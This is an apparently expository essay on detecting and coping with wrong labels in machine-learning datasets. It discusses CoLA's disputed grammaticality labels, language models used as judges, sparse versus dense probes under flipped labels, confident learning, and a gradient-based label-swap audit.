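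For length, one can use the number of tokens directly as a score. An AUC near 0 is as suspicious as one near 1, because it means the positive texts are nearly always shorter. It also helps to compare the classes in several length bands, because the AUC can be close to 0.5 even when length reveals the label. This can happen if all the texts in one class are of medium length and the other class contains both very short and very long texts.

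A logistic regression on word counts would catch "why" and "how". But by default, common tools discard punctuation and spaces and treat each number as a different word, so the regression would miss both endings in the ChatGPT dataset and might miss the numbers in the headlines. Keeping punctuation and replacing every number with a single symbol would help.

A high score from one of these rules is a reason to look at the data, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern belongs to the task. For example, a length rule should score very well on "isshort", where length is the task. The rules also find only the patterns someone thought to include, so they can miss unexpected ones that a shortlist of latents might reveal. It makes sense to run the rules first, because they take little compute, and then see which latents or probes do better.

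A length rule can also put a probe's score in perspective. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to locate the step at which a model's attempt at a maths problem went irrecoverably wrong. They restarted two Qwen3 models from different points in failed solutions and recorded how often the models still reached the right answer. The failing step was the first from which the estimated success rate stayed at or below 10%. They then trained probes to find this step from activations, and compared them with the rule

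predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

where L is the number of steps in the solution and f is a single number fitted on other problems. The rule works because failures tend to come late. In the smaller model, the median failing step was 70% of the way through.

The rule's prediction was within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time on the smaller model. The probe trained to find the failing step averaged 46.3% by the same measure and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Without the rule for comparison, 46.3% might have looked like good evidence that the activations mark the point of failure. The activations may still contain some relevant information, because an average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups. The researchers also suspect that their labels are too noisy to show everything the probes have learned, since each label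 is based on only a few restarts.

The same researchers tested probes on the easier question of whether a solution's final answer was correct. The probes had an AUC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number and length of its sentences. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of five variables, the probes' AUC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, a loss of more than a quarter of their advantage over chance. Removing the influence of the final token in the same way on the ChatGPT task would show how much those probes had learned about writing style.

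## Disputed labels in the CoLA grammar dataset

In the ChatGPT dataset, the labels were correct, and the problem was how the texts ended. Kantamneni and colleagues also used a latent to look for wrong labels in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a standard test of whether a classifier can tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. They estimated that a quarter of its labels were wrong. However, the estimate comes from language models that applied a different standard from CoLA's, and some of the sentences that raised their suspicion are correct English.

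### Where the sentences and labels come from

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA to test how much of a native speaker's grammatical knowledge neural networks acquire. Linguists support their theories with invented example sentences, and put an asterisk before the ones that native speakers reject. Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including textbooks, articles and a dissertation. They kept the linguists' verdicts as labels wherever they could, and 70.5% of the sentences are labelled acceptable.

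A sentence is acceptable if it sounds right to native speakers, and grammatical if a formal grammar allows it. Kantamneni and colleagues use "grammatical" for both, which matters little here. The choice of which faults to count matters more. CoLA includes sentences with a wrong word form ("Maryann should leaving"), a wrong structure ("What did Bill buy potatoes and?") or an impossible combination of meanings ("Kim persuaded it to rain"). Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences whose only fault is breaking a rule taught at school, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, because linguists don't consider these rules part of a native speaker's grammar.

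They also edited some examples by hand, replacing rare words, completing fragments, and splitting examples with optional words into separate sentences. Fewer than 3% of the examples had marks for intermediate judgments. They dropped those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "*?" as unacceptable.

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. The students' majority judgment contradicted the label for 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two percentage points of this to errors in scanning the publications, which can garble a sentence or lose its asterisk, and the other 11 to missing context or dialect differences.

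On average, each student agreed with CoLA on 86.1% of the sentences and with the majority of students on 93%. Part of this gap arises because each student's vote counts towards the majority. But the gap also suggests that the students tended to agree with each other about some sentences and disagree with the linguists who published them. The 13% is therefore a rate of disagreement, and the rate of plain errors may be much lower.

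### The sentences that the latent and the dense probe flagged

Latent 369585 comes from the widest of the three SAEs, which has about a million latents. It has an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA and appears to fire on ungrammatical text. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences labelled acceptable that activated it most strongly, and many of them looked ungrammatical. They later did the same with a dense probe, listing the sentences labelled acceptable that it scored as most likely to be unacceptable. The table combines the top five from each method. A dash means the sentence was not in that method's top five.

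| Sentence labelled acceptable | Latent's activation | Dense probe's probability of "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| An example of these substances be tobacco. | 14.9 | 0.89 |
| In front of them happen. | – | 0.93 |
| Rub the cloth on the baby torn. | – | 0.93 |
| Susan hopes herself to sleep. | – | 0.89 |
| Who did you give pictures of to friends of? | – | 0.91 |
| I don't remember what all I said? | 23.1 | – |
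| He will can go | 14.4 | – |
| Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did. | 14.9 | – |
| Aphrodite said he would free the animals and free the animals he will | 15.9 | – |

The tobacco sentence, the only one on both lists, is the most likely to be mislabeled, because standard English requires "is" instead of "be". The asterisk may have been lost in scanning, or a textbook may have printed the sentence without one in an exercise on correcting mistakes.

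"In front of them happen" has no subject and looks like part of a longer sentence. "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" seems to mean that someone should rub the cloth until it tears, but few speakers would say it that way. "Susan hopes herself to sleep" follows the pattern of "Susan cried herself to sleep" with a verb that doesn't fit it. Most readers would probably reject all three as ungrammatical.

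"Who did you give pictures of to friends of?" is harder to judge. The answer would be one person who is both in the pictures and a friend of the people receiving them, so a single "who" fills two gaps. English allows this in "Which report did you file without reading?", where the report is the object of both verbs. A linguist might well have chosen the sentence because it is acceptable but hard to understand.

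"I don't remember what all I said?" is a statement with a question mark, but its wording is normal for some speakers. *The Prosody of Quantifier Stranding under WH-movement in West Ulster English*, McCloskey's notes on an Irish dialect, gives the example "Who all did you meet when you were in Derry?" That example is also in CoLA, labelled acceptable.

"He will can go" has two modal verbs in a row, which standard English doesn't allow. But some speakers of Scots and Southern American English combine modals, as in "might could". In a copy of CoLA on Hugging Face that lists each sentence's source, "The boys should could all go" is labeled acceptable and "He can can go" unacceptable, though both come from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. The label for "He will can go" may reflect a dialect or be a mistake.

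The Gilgamesh sentence is grammatical. Linguists call the construction predicate preposing or VP-preposing, because the verb phrase comes before the subject. Webelhuth (2007), in *Complex topic-comment structures in HPSG*, cites an example from the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, in which people went to Canada to learn, "and learn we did". According to earlier research that Webelhuth builds on, speakers use the construction to affirm something already mentioned explicitly. It would be odd to say "I want to buy a car, and have enough money I do", because nobody has mentioned having enough money. The Gilgamesh sentence meets the condition, since its first half mentions seducing Ishtar.

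The Aphrodite sentence uses the same construction after a report of what someone said. Like *Core Syntax*, *VP-Preposing and Constituency "Paradox"* uses such an example, "John said he would arrive on Tuesday, and arrive he did, on Tuesday". The Aphrodite sentence is a little awkward because it changes from "would" to "will", and it lacks a comma and a full stop, but it is grammatical.

Only one of the latent's five sentences is clearly mislabelled. Two are correctly labelled, and the right label for the other two depends on dialect. Four of the dense probe's five sentences look mislabelled, including the one it shares with the latent. Five sentences are too few to rank the methods, but these lists give no reason to think the latent is better at finding wrong labels. The latent may respond to rare word orders as well as ungrammatical ones, since both are unusual in the general text used to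 train the SAE.

The latent may also respond to punctuation. The researchers read activations at the last token, which in the highest-scoring sentence is the misplaced question mark. Subhash and Josh's first post about the project gave an earlier list of flagged sentences, and the second was a question that began with a lowercase letter and ended with a full stop. Correcting the punctuation of such sentences and measuring the latent again would show how much of its activation comes from the grammar.

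The earlier list has another correct sentence, "This hat I believe that he was wearing", which puts the object first for emphasis. It also has a sentence containing "had recounted as story", where "as" is almost certainly a misprint for "a". It makes sense to correct that text and then recheck the label, since the author judged a different sentence. Other faults of this kind are easy to find by reading the data. In the copy of CoLA on Hugging Face, one sentence labeled acceptable, about a poisoned robe, ends with part of an instruction to treat "a poisoned robe" as a noun phrase, which evidently came from a textbook exercise.

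Subhash and Josh also looked for wrong labels among sentences that were labelled unacceptable but did not activate the latent. Some of these seemed grammatical to them. Their random sample included "They persuaded it to rain" and "The politician perjured his aide". The first is nearly identical to Warstadt and colleagues' example of an impossible combination of meanings, so its label follows CoLA's rules. The second uses "perjure" with an object it cannot take. A latent that responds mainly to broken sentence structure would not activate on either.

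### Three language models as judges

To estimate how many labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences from CoLA, and took the majority verdict as the correct label. This verdict differed from CoLA's label for 25% of the sentences, nearly twice the rate for the PhD students' majority. It also differed for all nine sentences in the table, including the one about Gilgamesh.

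A rule that calls every sentence acceptable would agree with 70.5% of CoLA's labels. The judges agreed with 75%, only slightly more, and the students' majority agreed with 87%. Because agreement can be high simply when one label is common, Warstadt and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.713 between the students' verdicts and the labels. This correlation is about 0 for unrelated verdicts, however common one label is, and 1 for perfect agreement. The same statistic for the language models would help to show whether they were judging the same property as CoLA's sources.

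The prompt suggests that they weren't. According to a footnote in their post, Subhash and Josh asked the models to assess both grammar and punctuation, and told them that a correct sentence must have "appropriate punctuation, such as a period at the end for declarative sentences". They had first asked only about acceptability, but thought the models then made basic mistakes, such as accepting sentences without full stops. Those were not mistakes by CoLA's standard, because punctuation is a convention of writing that people learn at school, much like the rules that Warstadt and colleagues deliberately excluded. Subhash and Josh acknowledged that their results were sensitive to the prompt.

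Missing full stops are common in at least part of CoLA. In 100 consecutive rows of the first public copy to give only sentences and labels, 69 sentences are labelled acceptable, and 25 of those have no final punctuation, including "Alison ran" and "Paul had two affairs". A judge that followed the prompt exactly would contradict all 25 labels because of punctuation alone.

These rows are not a random sample. They share characters such as Anson with sentences from *Core Syntax*, so most or all of them probably come from that book. It supplied 948 sentences, or 9% of CoLA. Missing punctuation would explain about two of the 25 percentage points if it were this common only in that book, but it could explain all 25 if it were equally common everywhere. Counting the unpunctuated sentences among the 1,000 would show how much it matters. All three judges date from 2024 and current models are much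 stronger, but a stronger model might follow the instruction about full stops even more strictly.

Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, also tested 469 data points from Adger's *Core Syntax* on 440 people without specialist training. At least 98% of the results agreed with Adger's judgments. The CoLA labels from the book may not be 98% correct, though. Warstadt and colleagues point out that replication studies of this kind often ask which of two similar sentences sounds better, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about whether either sentence is acceptable. Even so, 98% agreement is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the book's judgments being wrong.

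The students' verdicts roughly limit how many of the judges' objections could be justified. If 13% of the labels are wrong, that is 130 in 1,000, so at least 120 of the judges' 250 objections are mistaken. If only the scanning errors count as wrong labels, at most about 20 objections are justified. These limits are approximate because the students judged only 200 sentences, half of them from publications reserved for testing. The true rate of disagreement could easily be four or five percentage points higher or lower than 13%.

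An audit could reduce this uncertainty by checking the disputed sentences against their sources. According to CoLA's documentation, *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (2018), each row has a code for its source and a column with the original author's mark. An auditor can look up a sentence such as "He will can go", check whether the source marks it with an asterisk, and read what the author wrote about it. This would separate errors made while compiling the dataset from the original authors' judgments that some speakers reject. Native speakers could then judge the sentences in the second group, with the punctuation corrected and the original context supplied.

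### What equal accuracy implies

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared three classifiers trained on CoLA's original labels: a dense probe, a sparse probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only latent 369585. On held-out sentences, all three matched the judge labels about as often as the original labels did. On the disputed sentences, where the judges had contradicted the original label, the single-latent classifier matched the judges most often, followed by the sparse probe. The dense probe matched them much less often.

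This need not conflict with their conclusion that baselines find the same errors. CoLA has only two labels, so a classifier that matches the judges on a disputed sentence must contradict CoLA. The comparison therefore measures how often each classifier disagrees with the labels it was trained on, and a classifier that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would score zero. To know whether this disagreement is useful, one also has to count how often each classifier disagrees with CoLA on sentences where the judges accept CoLA's label.

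Equal overall accuracy determines the balance between the two. Treat the judge labels as the truth for the moment, and let r be the share of original labels that are wrong. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on texts with wrong labels and b its accuracy on texts with right ones. Its overall accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

The original labels have an accuracy of 1 − r. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

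r × a = (1 − r) × (1 − b)

The left side is the share of all texts on which the classifier contradicts the original label and is right, and the right side is the share on which it contradicts the label and is wrong. Since the two are equal, the classifier is right on exactly half of the texts where it contradicts the label.

If r = 0.25, 250 of 1,000 texts have wrong labels. A classifier that is correct on 60% of those 250 texts contradicts 150 wrong labels. If its overall accuracy is 75%, it is correct on 80% of the other 750 texts, so it also contradicts 150 right labels. The table compares it with two other invented classifiers that have the same overall accuracy.

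| Correct on texts with wrong labels | Correct on texts with right labels | Labels contradicted | Of these, actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 300 | 150 |
| 40% | 86.7% | 200 | 100 |
| 20% | 93.3% | 100 | 50 |

The first classifier finds three times as many of the wrong labels as the last because it objects more often, but its objections are no more likely to be right. The single latent's lead over the dense probe could have the same cause. Kantamneni and colleagues say only that the overall accuracies are about the same, so they could differ slightly. If a classifier's accuracy were 77% instead of 75%, its correct objections would outnumber its mistaken ones by 20 in every 1,000 texts.

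If half of the labels that differ from the classifier's answers are wrong, the classifier is still useful for choosing which examples to read, since a label picked at random would be wrong only a quarter of the time. But replacing all of these labels with the classifier's answers would not improve the dataset. In the first row of the table, it would correct 150 labels and make 150 correct ones wrong, leaving 250 wrong labels as before.

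The strongest objections may be right more often than this average. If 45 of the strongest 50 (90%) were right and only 105 of the other 250 (42%) were, half of the total would still be right. A dense probe can therefore put convincing errors at the top of its list, as it did in the first table, and still contradict far fewer wrong labels overall than the latent does. But a high score doesn't guarantee a better hit rate, as the latent's top five show.

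Subhash and Josh thought the single latent did better on the disputed labels because it is not flexible enough to fit wrong ones, whereas a dense probe has thousands of weights and can fit errors in its training data. This may be part of the explanation, and experiments with deliberately flipped labels can test it more directly because the correct answers are known. But the dense probe may also have learned some of CoLA's actual conventions. If it learned from other examples that linguists accept fronted verb phrases and disregard full stops, its predictions would match CoLA's labels on such sentences, which would count against it in the comparison.

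The judges and the latent can also make the same mistake. The judges rejected the Gilgamesh sentence and the latent activated strongly on it, so the comparison counts that activation as a success. If the judges tend to reject rare constructions and the latent tends to activate on them, judge labels will make the latent look better at finding errors than it is. Having experts settle each disagreement without seeing either answer, as Nahum and colleagues did, would avoid this problem if the experts used CoLA's definition of acceptability.

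### Errors and reasonable disagreement

Even careful experts may disagree about some sentences. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu et al., 2025) studies how to find wrong labels in tasks where more than one answer can be justified, such as recognising emotions. It calls a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen a different one can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. By this test, the label "acceptable" is reasonable for the sentence with "what all", because a speaker who never says "what all" can recognise that others do. It is hard to think of a similar defence for labelling "In front of them happen" acceptable.

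Chochlakis and colleagues warn that comparing labels with a language model's own predictions treats every different perspective as an error. They instead include the text and its existing label among the worked examples in a prompt, then ask the model to label the same text. Since the model could copy the existing label, they take a different answer as a sign that the label is unreasonable, and use the new answer as a correction.

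To test the method, they replaced some of the labels in the prompts with random ones. A good checker should copy most of the original labels but few of the random ones. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did this, and when they were given a random label, their answers were closer to the original label than to the random one. Smaller models tended to copy whichever label was in the prompt. The larger models' results are encouraging, but the random labels were usually implausible. It is much harder to tell an error from a label that reflects a minority dialect.

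For CoLA, the method would test whether a model rates a linguist's "acceptable" label as plausible, rather than whether the model would label the sentence acceptable itself. This should avoid flagging some correct labels that the three judges rejected. It could also miss some errors, because a model might rate a wrong label as plausible. The examples in the prompt would have to include unpunctuated sentences labelled acceptable, so that the model could learn that punctuation doesn't matter.

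A high error rate can be a sign that the original annotators and the people checking them were answering different questions. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, argue that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, the cause is probably faulty guidelines rather than careless annotators. They rechecked tweets labelled for the writer's opinion or for hate speech, after collecting other posts by the same writers. By their new guidelines, 31.7% of the labels for stance on issues such as abortion were wrong, as were 23.3% of the sentiment labels and 48.7% of the hate-speech labels.

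The last figure is based on only 76 tweets, all of which had already divided the original annotators, so it is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. The stance figure is more informative about guidelines. The original annotators judged what a single tweet expressed, while Xiao and colleagues used more evidence to judge what its writer believed. A label can therefore be right about the tweet but wrong about the writer. Similarly, "Paul had two affairs" is an acceptable English sentence but fails a test that requires a full stop.

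## Deliberately flipped labels and labels a model has memorised

Nobody knows exactly which of CoLA's labels are wrong, so we can't use the dataset to determine whether sparse probes resist wrong labels better than dense ones. Subhash and Josh tested this by randomly flipping some training labels and keeping the test labels clean. They expected sparse probes to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have little capacity to fit the flipped labels. Their first results, in 2024, supported this, but their larger study in 2025 did not.

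They flipped up to half of the labels. Real datasets can also have many wrong labels. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that in one evaluation set from DetectRL, a collection of human and machine-written texts, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human were written by a machine.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

A linear classifier with two inputs separates points on a plane with a straight line. If three points don't lie on one line, it can separate them however they are labelled. With four points at the corners of a square, it can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails on the two in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. Adding a third input that lifts one corner off the plane would make all 16 separable.

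A linear classifier with d inputs and a constant can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in some special way. Gemma-2-9B's activation vectors have about 3,500 numbers, and the training sets had at most 1,024 texts. A dense probe can therefore fit all the training labels, even if they are random.

A probe with 128 latents can fit far fewer labellings. By a counting theorem of Thomas Cover's, the share of all labellings of n points that it can separate is at most

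P(no more than 128 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin)

For 1,024 points, the expected number of heads is about 511, and the chance of getting 128 or fewer is below 1 in 10^140. For the square, the same formula gives the chance of at most two heads in three tosses, which is 14/16.

This rules out a perfect fit to random labels, but a sparse probe can still fit some of the wrong ones. Flipped labels also make it harder to choose the latents. Suppose the classes are equally large and a share η of the labels in each is flipped. The texts labelled "complaint" are then a mixture of 1 − η real complaints and η other messages, and the reverse holds for the texts labelled "other". The expected difference in means for any latent becomes

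(1 − 2η) × (its difference with correct labels)

Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the order-number latent's difference from 3.5 to 1.4 and the dissatisfaction latent's from 1.5 to 0.6. The order-number latent still ranks higher, but differences that arise by chance do not shrink, so useless latents are more likely to reach the shortlist.

The argument for sparse probes also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the text. But the shop's staff mislabelled sarcastic complaints. An SAE might well have a latent for sarcasm, in which case a sparse probe could fit all of those errors with a single weight.

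### What regularisation changes

A dense probe can fit every wrong label, but an L2 penalty on its weights can prevent this. To fit one mislabelled text, the probe has to put weight on whatever distinguishes that text from similar ones, which lowers the loss on only that text. Weight on a pattern shared by hundreds of texts lowers the loss on all of them. A strong enough penalty therefore preserves the shared pattern but outweighs the reduction in loss from fitting a single exception.

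Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained probes on features from three image networks, using 5,000 pictures in ten classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, a probe on all 1,280 dimensions of one network classified 49.0% of clean test images correctly. When they kept only about 60 principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, accuracy rose to 85.0%. With correct labels, it had been 88.8%.

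The first probe used a default penalty. When Wang and Zhang tuned the penalty on 1,000 correctly labelled images, the probe on all dimensions reached 85.9%, compared with 85.3% for a probe on principal components with both the penalty and the number of components tuned. The full probe with a tuned penalty did better in all six combinations of network and noise level. Replacing the principal components with random directions still gave roughly 40% to 75% of the gain over the default probe, so much of the benefit came from having fewer inputs. If the same is true of text, a few latents might protect a poorly tuned probe from wrong labels even if their meanings contribute little.

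A researcher with a noisy dataset may have no clean labels to tune on. If the flips are random and equally common in two balanced classes, the AUC measured on flipped validation labels is on average

(1 − 2η) × true AUC + η

because a pair with one wrong label contributes 0.5 and a pair with two wrong labels counts in reverse. With 30% flipped, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 scores 0.68 and one with 0.90 scores 0.66. The better probe still scores higher on average, but on 200 validation texts chance typically moves each score by about 0.04. The best penalty is therefore hard to identify just when it matters most.

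### Two experiments with opposite results

Both experiments with flipped labels used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and compared a sparse probe with logistic regression on the full vector.

| | 2024 post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Over 60 | 113 |
| SAE width | About a million | About 16,000 |
| Latents per probe | 100 | 128 |
| Penalty on the sparse probe | L2 | L1 |
| Main measure | Share of datasets on which the sparse probe was ahead | Average difference in AUC |

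In the post, Subhash and Josh report that with 30% of labels flipped, the sparse probe was ahead on more than 40% of datasets. At higher noise levels it was ahead on more than 60%, and by larger margins. In the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues tested 11 noise levels from 0 to 50% and found no average gain at any of them. They found no gain on Llama-3.1-8B either.

The results for 30% noise don't necessarily conflict, because a probe that is ahead on a little over 40% of datasets could easily have an average advantage that is zero or negative. The results for higher noise are harder to reconcile, because in the paper the noise level had little effect on how often the sparse probe was ahead.

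The mix of datasets may partly explain this. The post's largest gains were on tasks 65 to 85, which ask whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room". These are ideal for a sparse probe because the SAE often has a latent for the phrase itself. These 21 tasks make up about a third of 60 datasets but less than a fifth of 113.

The choice of SAE may also have made the sparse probes in the post look better than they are. Subhash and Josh compared several SAEs in their experiments with small training sets, picked the one that most often beat the baselines on the test data, and used it for the flipped labels too. Picking the SAE with the best test results overstates how good it is, though less so when the later experiment is different. The penalty and the number of latents also changed, and only an experiment that varied these one at a time could show which change reversed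 the result.

### Adding sparse probes to a researcher's other methods

In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse probes would help someone who already has good methods. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test. The existing methods were logistic regression on the full vector, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then repeated the choice with sparse probes among the options, and used the change in test AUC to measure the benefit of adding them.

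This value can be negative. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while a sparse probe has 0.92 and 0.89, someone choosing by validation AUC would pick the sparse probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Sparse probes gave no meaningful improvement with smaller training sets or unbalanced classes.

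The procedure needs reliable validation labels, so the researchers did not use it for flipped labels and instead compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. They made the same kind of comparison on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, and the sparse probes often did worse. A latent with a clear meaning can still be narrower than the property a label records. For example, one latent detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all.

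The sparse probes did better when they could use the whole text. With only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave them each latent's maximum over all tokens, on a random sample of 60 datasets, and they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. This comparison was unfair because only the sparse probes saw every token, so the researchers added a dense probe that also did. Its score for a text is

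Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ e^(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects there. For example, q could put most of the weight on the one sentence in which a customer complains. The sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7% when this probe was added to the baselines and validation data was used to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both kinds of probe.

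The three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, the only total up to 60 that fits them. If the count excluded some of the 60 datasets, the better baseline overturned only five of the sparse probes' wins. The average results on all 113 datasets are stronger evidence.

### Goodfire's results with Rakuten

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached a different conclusion in a project for the Japanese technology company Rakuten, described in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The team trained probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. To avoid training on customers' personal details, the team used synthetic messages, then tested the probes on real ones. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that SAEs are useful, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because it used Rakuten's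 private data.

Probes on latents found more of the personal details than probes on raw activations, especially in the real messages. They also beat dense probes that pooled information across tokens, but a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched them when detections had to have exactly the right boundaries and did better when partial matches counted. On English synthetic data alone, the dense probes did better than the probes on latents.

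Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies, and the probes classified individual tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the data was in Japanese. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions, while most earlier work used about 32 times as many. A larger SAE may split one broad concept into many narrow latents, which could generalise poorly.

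The team also deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of its training data, and reports that the sparse probes generally did better at these noise levels. This only weakly supports the original hypothesis, because the probes took all of an SAE's latents as input and were not restricted to a few meaningful ones. The wrong labels also replaced one kind of personal detail with another, such as labelling a phone number as an address, and never labelled a personal detail as ordinary text. A probe could still learn from these labels which tokens are personal details, even if it confused the kinds.

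The choice of classifier is another problem with the noise test. Nearly all the probes were random forests, which combine many decision trees, although boosted trees had worked better on raw activations in the main comparison. A tree usually splits the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, whose individual dimensions are largely arbitrary, as the rotation argument showed. A fairer test would include logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty.

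### Confident learning

Finding wrong labels is a different task from training a probe that is robust to them. A common method for finding them is confident learning, which compares each label with a prediction from a model trained without that label.

To apply it to the shop's 1,000 messages, one could split them at random into four groups of 250, train a classifier on three groups and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeating this for each group gives every message a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Otherwise, a classifier that had trained on a sarcastic complaint labelled "other" might predict "other" for that message whatever the text said.

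Next, the standard version sets a confidence threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on texts labelled with it. Suppose messages labelled "complaint" get an average probability of 0.7 for "complaint". A message labelled "other" then counts as a likely complaint if the classifier gives "complaint" a probability of at least 0.7. Counting these cases for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which classes are mislabelled as which others.

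As the RVL-CDIP audit found, this still won't reveal a mistake that annotators make consistently.

### How a network comes to agree with its wrong labels

Fine-tuning trains some or all of a network's weights, so it has far more capacity to fit wrong labels than a probe does. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which deep networks reached almost perfect training accuracy even though many of the labels were random. Fitting such labels is called memorisation because nothing in the text predicts them.

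According to research reviewed in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), networks tend to learn the patterns shared by correctly labelled examples first and memorise individual wrong labels later, which is why stopping training early can help. In the paper's own experiments, flipping 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset reduced a fine-tuned Qwen2 model's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%. The accuracy of Llama-2, a larger model, fell only from 94.1% to 85.1%.

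Once a network has fitted a wrong label, its predictions can no longer be used to find the error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* with an image network trained on human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels, but after 40 passes they differed from only 0.6%.

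The network's final-layer features failed in the same way. Early on, 39.2% of images had features closer to another class than to their labelled class, but after 40 passes only 2.9% did. The network had learned to give a cat labelled "dog" features like those of other images labelled "dog", so neither its prediction nor its final features indicated a mistake.

### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues looked for a signal that survives this process. They use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to each of the network's weights to fit an example better. Their audit needs only the final network and its labelled training data. It has five steps:

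1. For each example i with label y, compute the gradient g of its loss for one group of weights in each of the network's last four blocks.
2. Take the absolute value of each entry and divide by the sum of all of them. The result, q_i(y) = |g| / Σ|g|, is called the gradient allocation. It records which weights would change most but not by how much.
3. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label to get a profile μ for each class.
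4. Find the other class a whose profile is most similar to the example's allocation, and compute a new allocation as if a were the label.
5. Flag the original label if the new allocation fits class a better than the old one fitted class y.

To measure the fit in step 5, the audit uses the margin

m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − largest cos(q_i(y), μ_c) over the other classes c

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest for two vectors that point the same way. The audit flags a label if m_i(a) > m_i(y). This rule has no threshold to tune, and class a serves as the suggested correction.

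The method works because of how the gradient shrinks. If p is the probability the network gives to the label, then

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of (score for the label − weighted average of the other scores)

As the network fits a wrong label, p approaches 1 and the first factor approaches 0. The loss and the size of the gradient therefore resemble those of a correctly labelled example. Dividing by the sum in step 2 removes this factor. Absolute gradients of 6, 3 and 1 give the same allocation (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as gradients of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. A cat labelled "dog" still activates the earlier layers much as other cats do, so its allocation doesn't match that of a real dog.

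Most of the datasets in the earlier cases have only two classes. With two classes, swapping the label only reverses the sign of the score difference in the formula, and step 2 discards signs, so the allocation doesn't change. The audit then only checks which class profile the allocation resembles more, and it loses whatever information the swap adds when there are more classes.

### Results on text and the estimated error rate

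The audit separated wrong labels from right ones with an average AUC of 0.949 across 22 combinations of image network and noisy labels. Wrong labels were much harder to find in text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two older language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on four datasets, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B on one. NoisyAG-News, which sorts news into four topics, had real human errors in its labels. The researchers flipped labels in the other three datasets, which cover film-review sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Each figure in the table is the average of five training runs.

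| Model and dataset | Labels wrong | Labels flagged | AUC of the audit | Best other score from the final model | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, NoisyAG-News | 37.4% | 0.8% | 0.765 | 0.576 | 0.845 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 39.4% | 9.9% | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.679 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 38.8% | 25.1% | 0.714 | 0.655 | 0.683 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 40.1% | 4.5% | 0.713 | 0.582 | 0.838 |
| DeBERTa, NoisyAG-News | 37.4% | 2.6% | 0.716 | 0.505 | 0.841 |
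| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 39.4% | 11.6% | 0.703 | 0.578 | 0.706 |
| DeBERTa, QQP | 38.8% | 3.8% | 0.645 | 0.513 | 0.591 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 40.1% | 12.2% | 0.816 | 0.565 | 0.818 |
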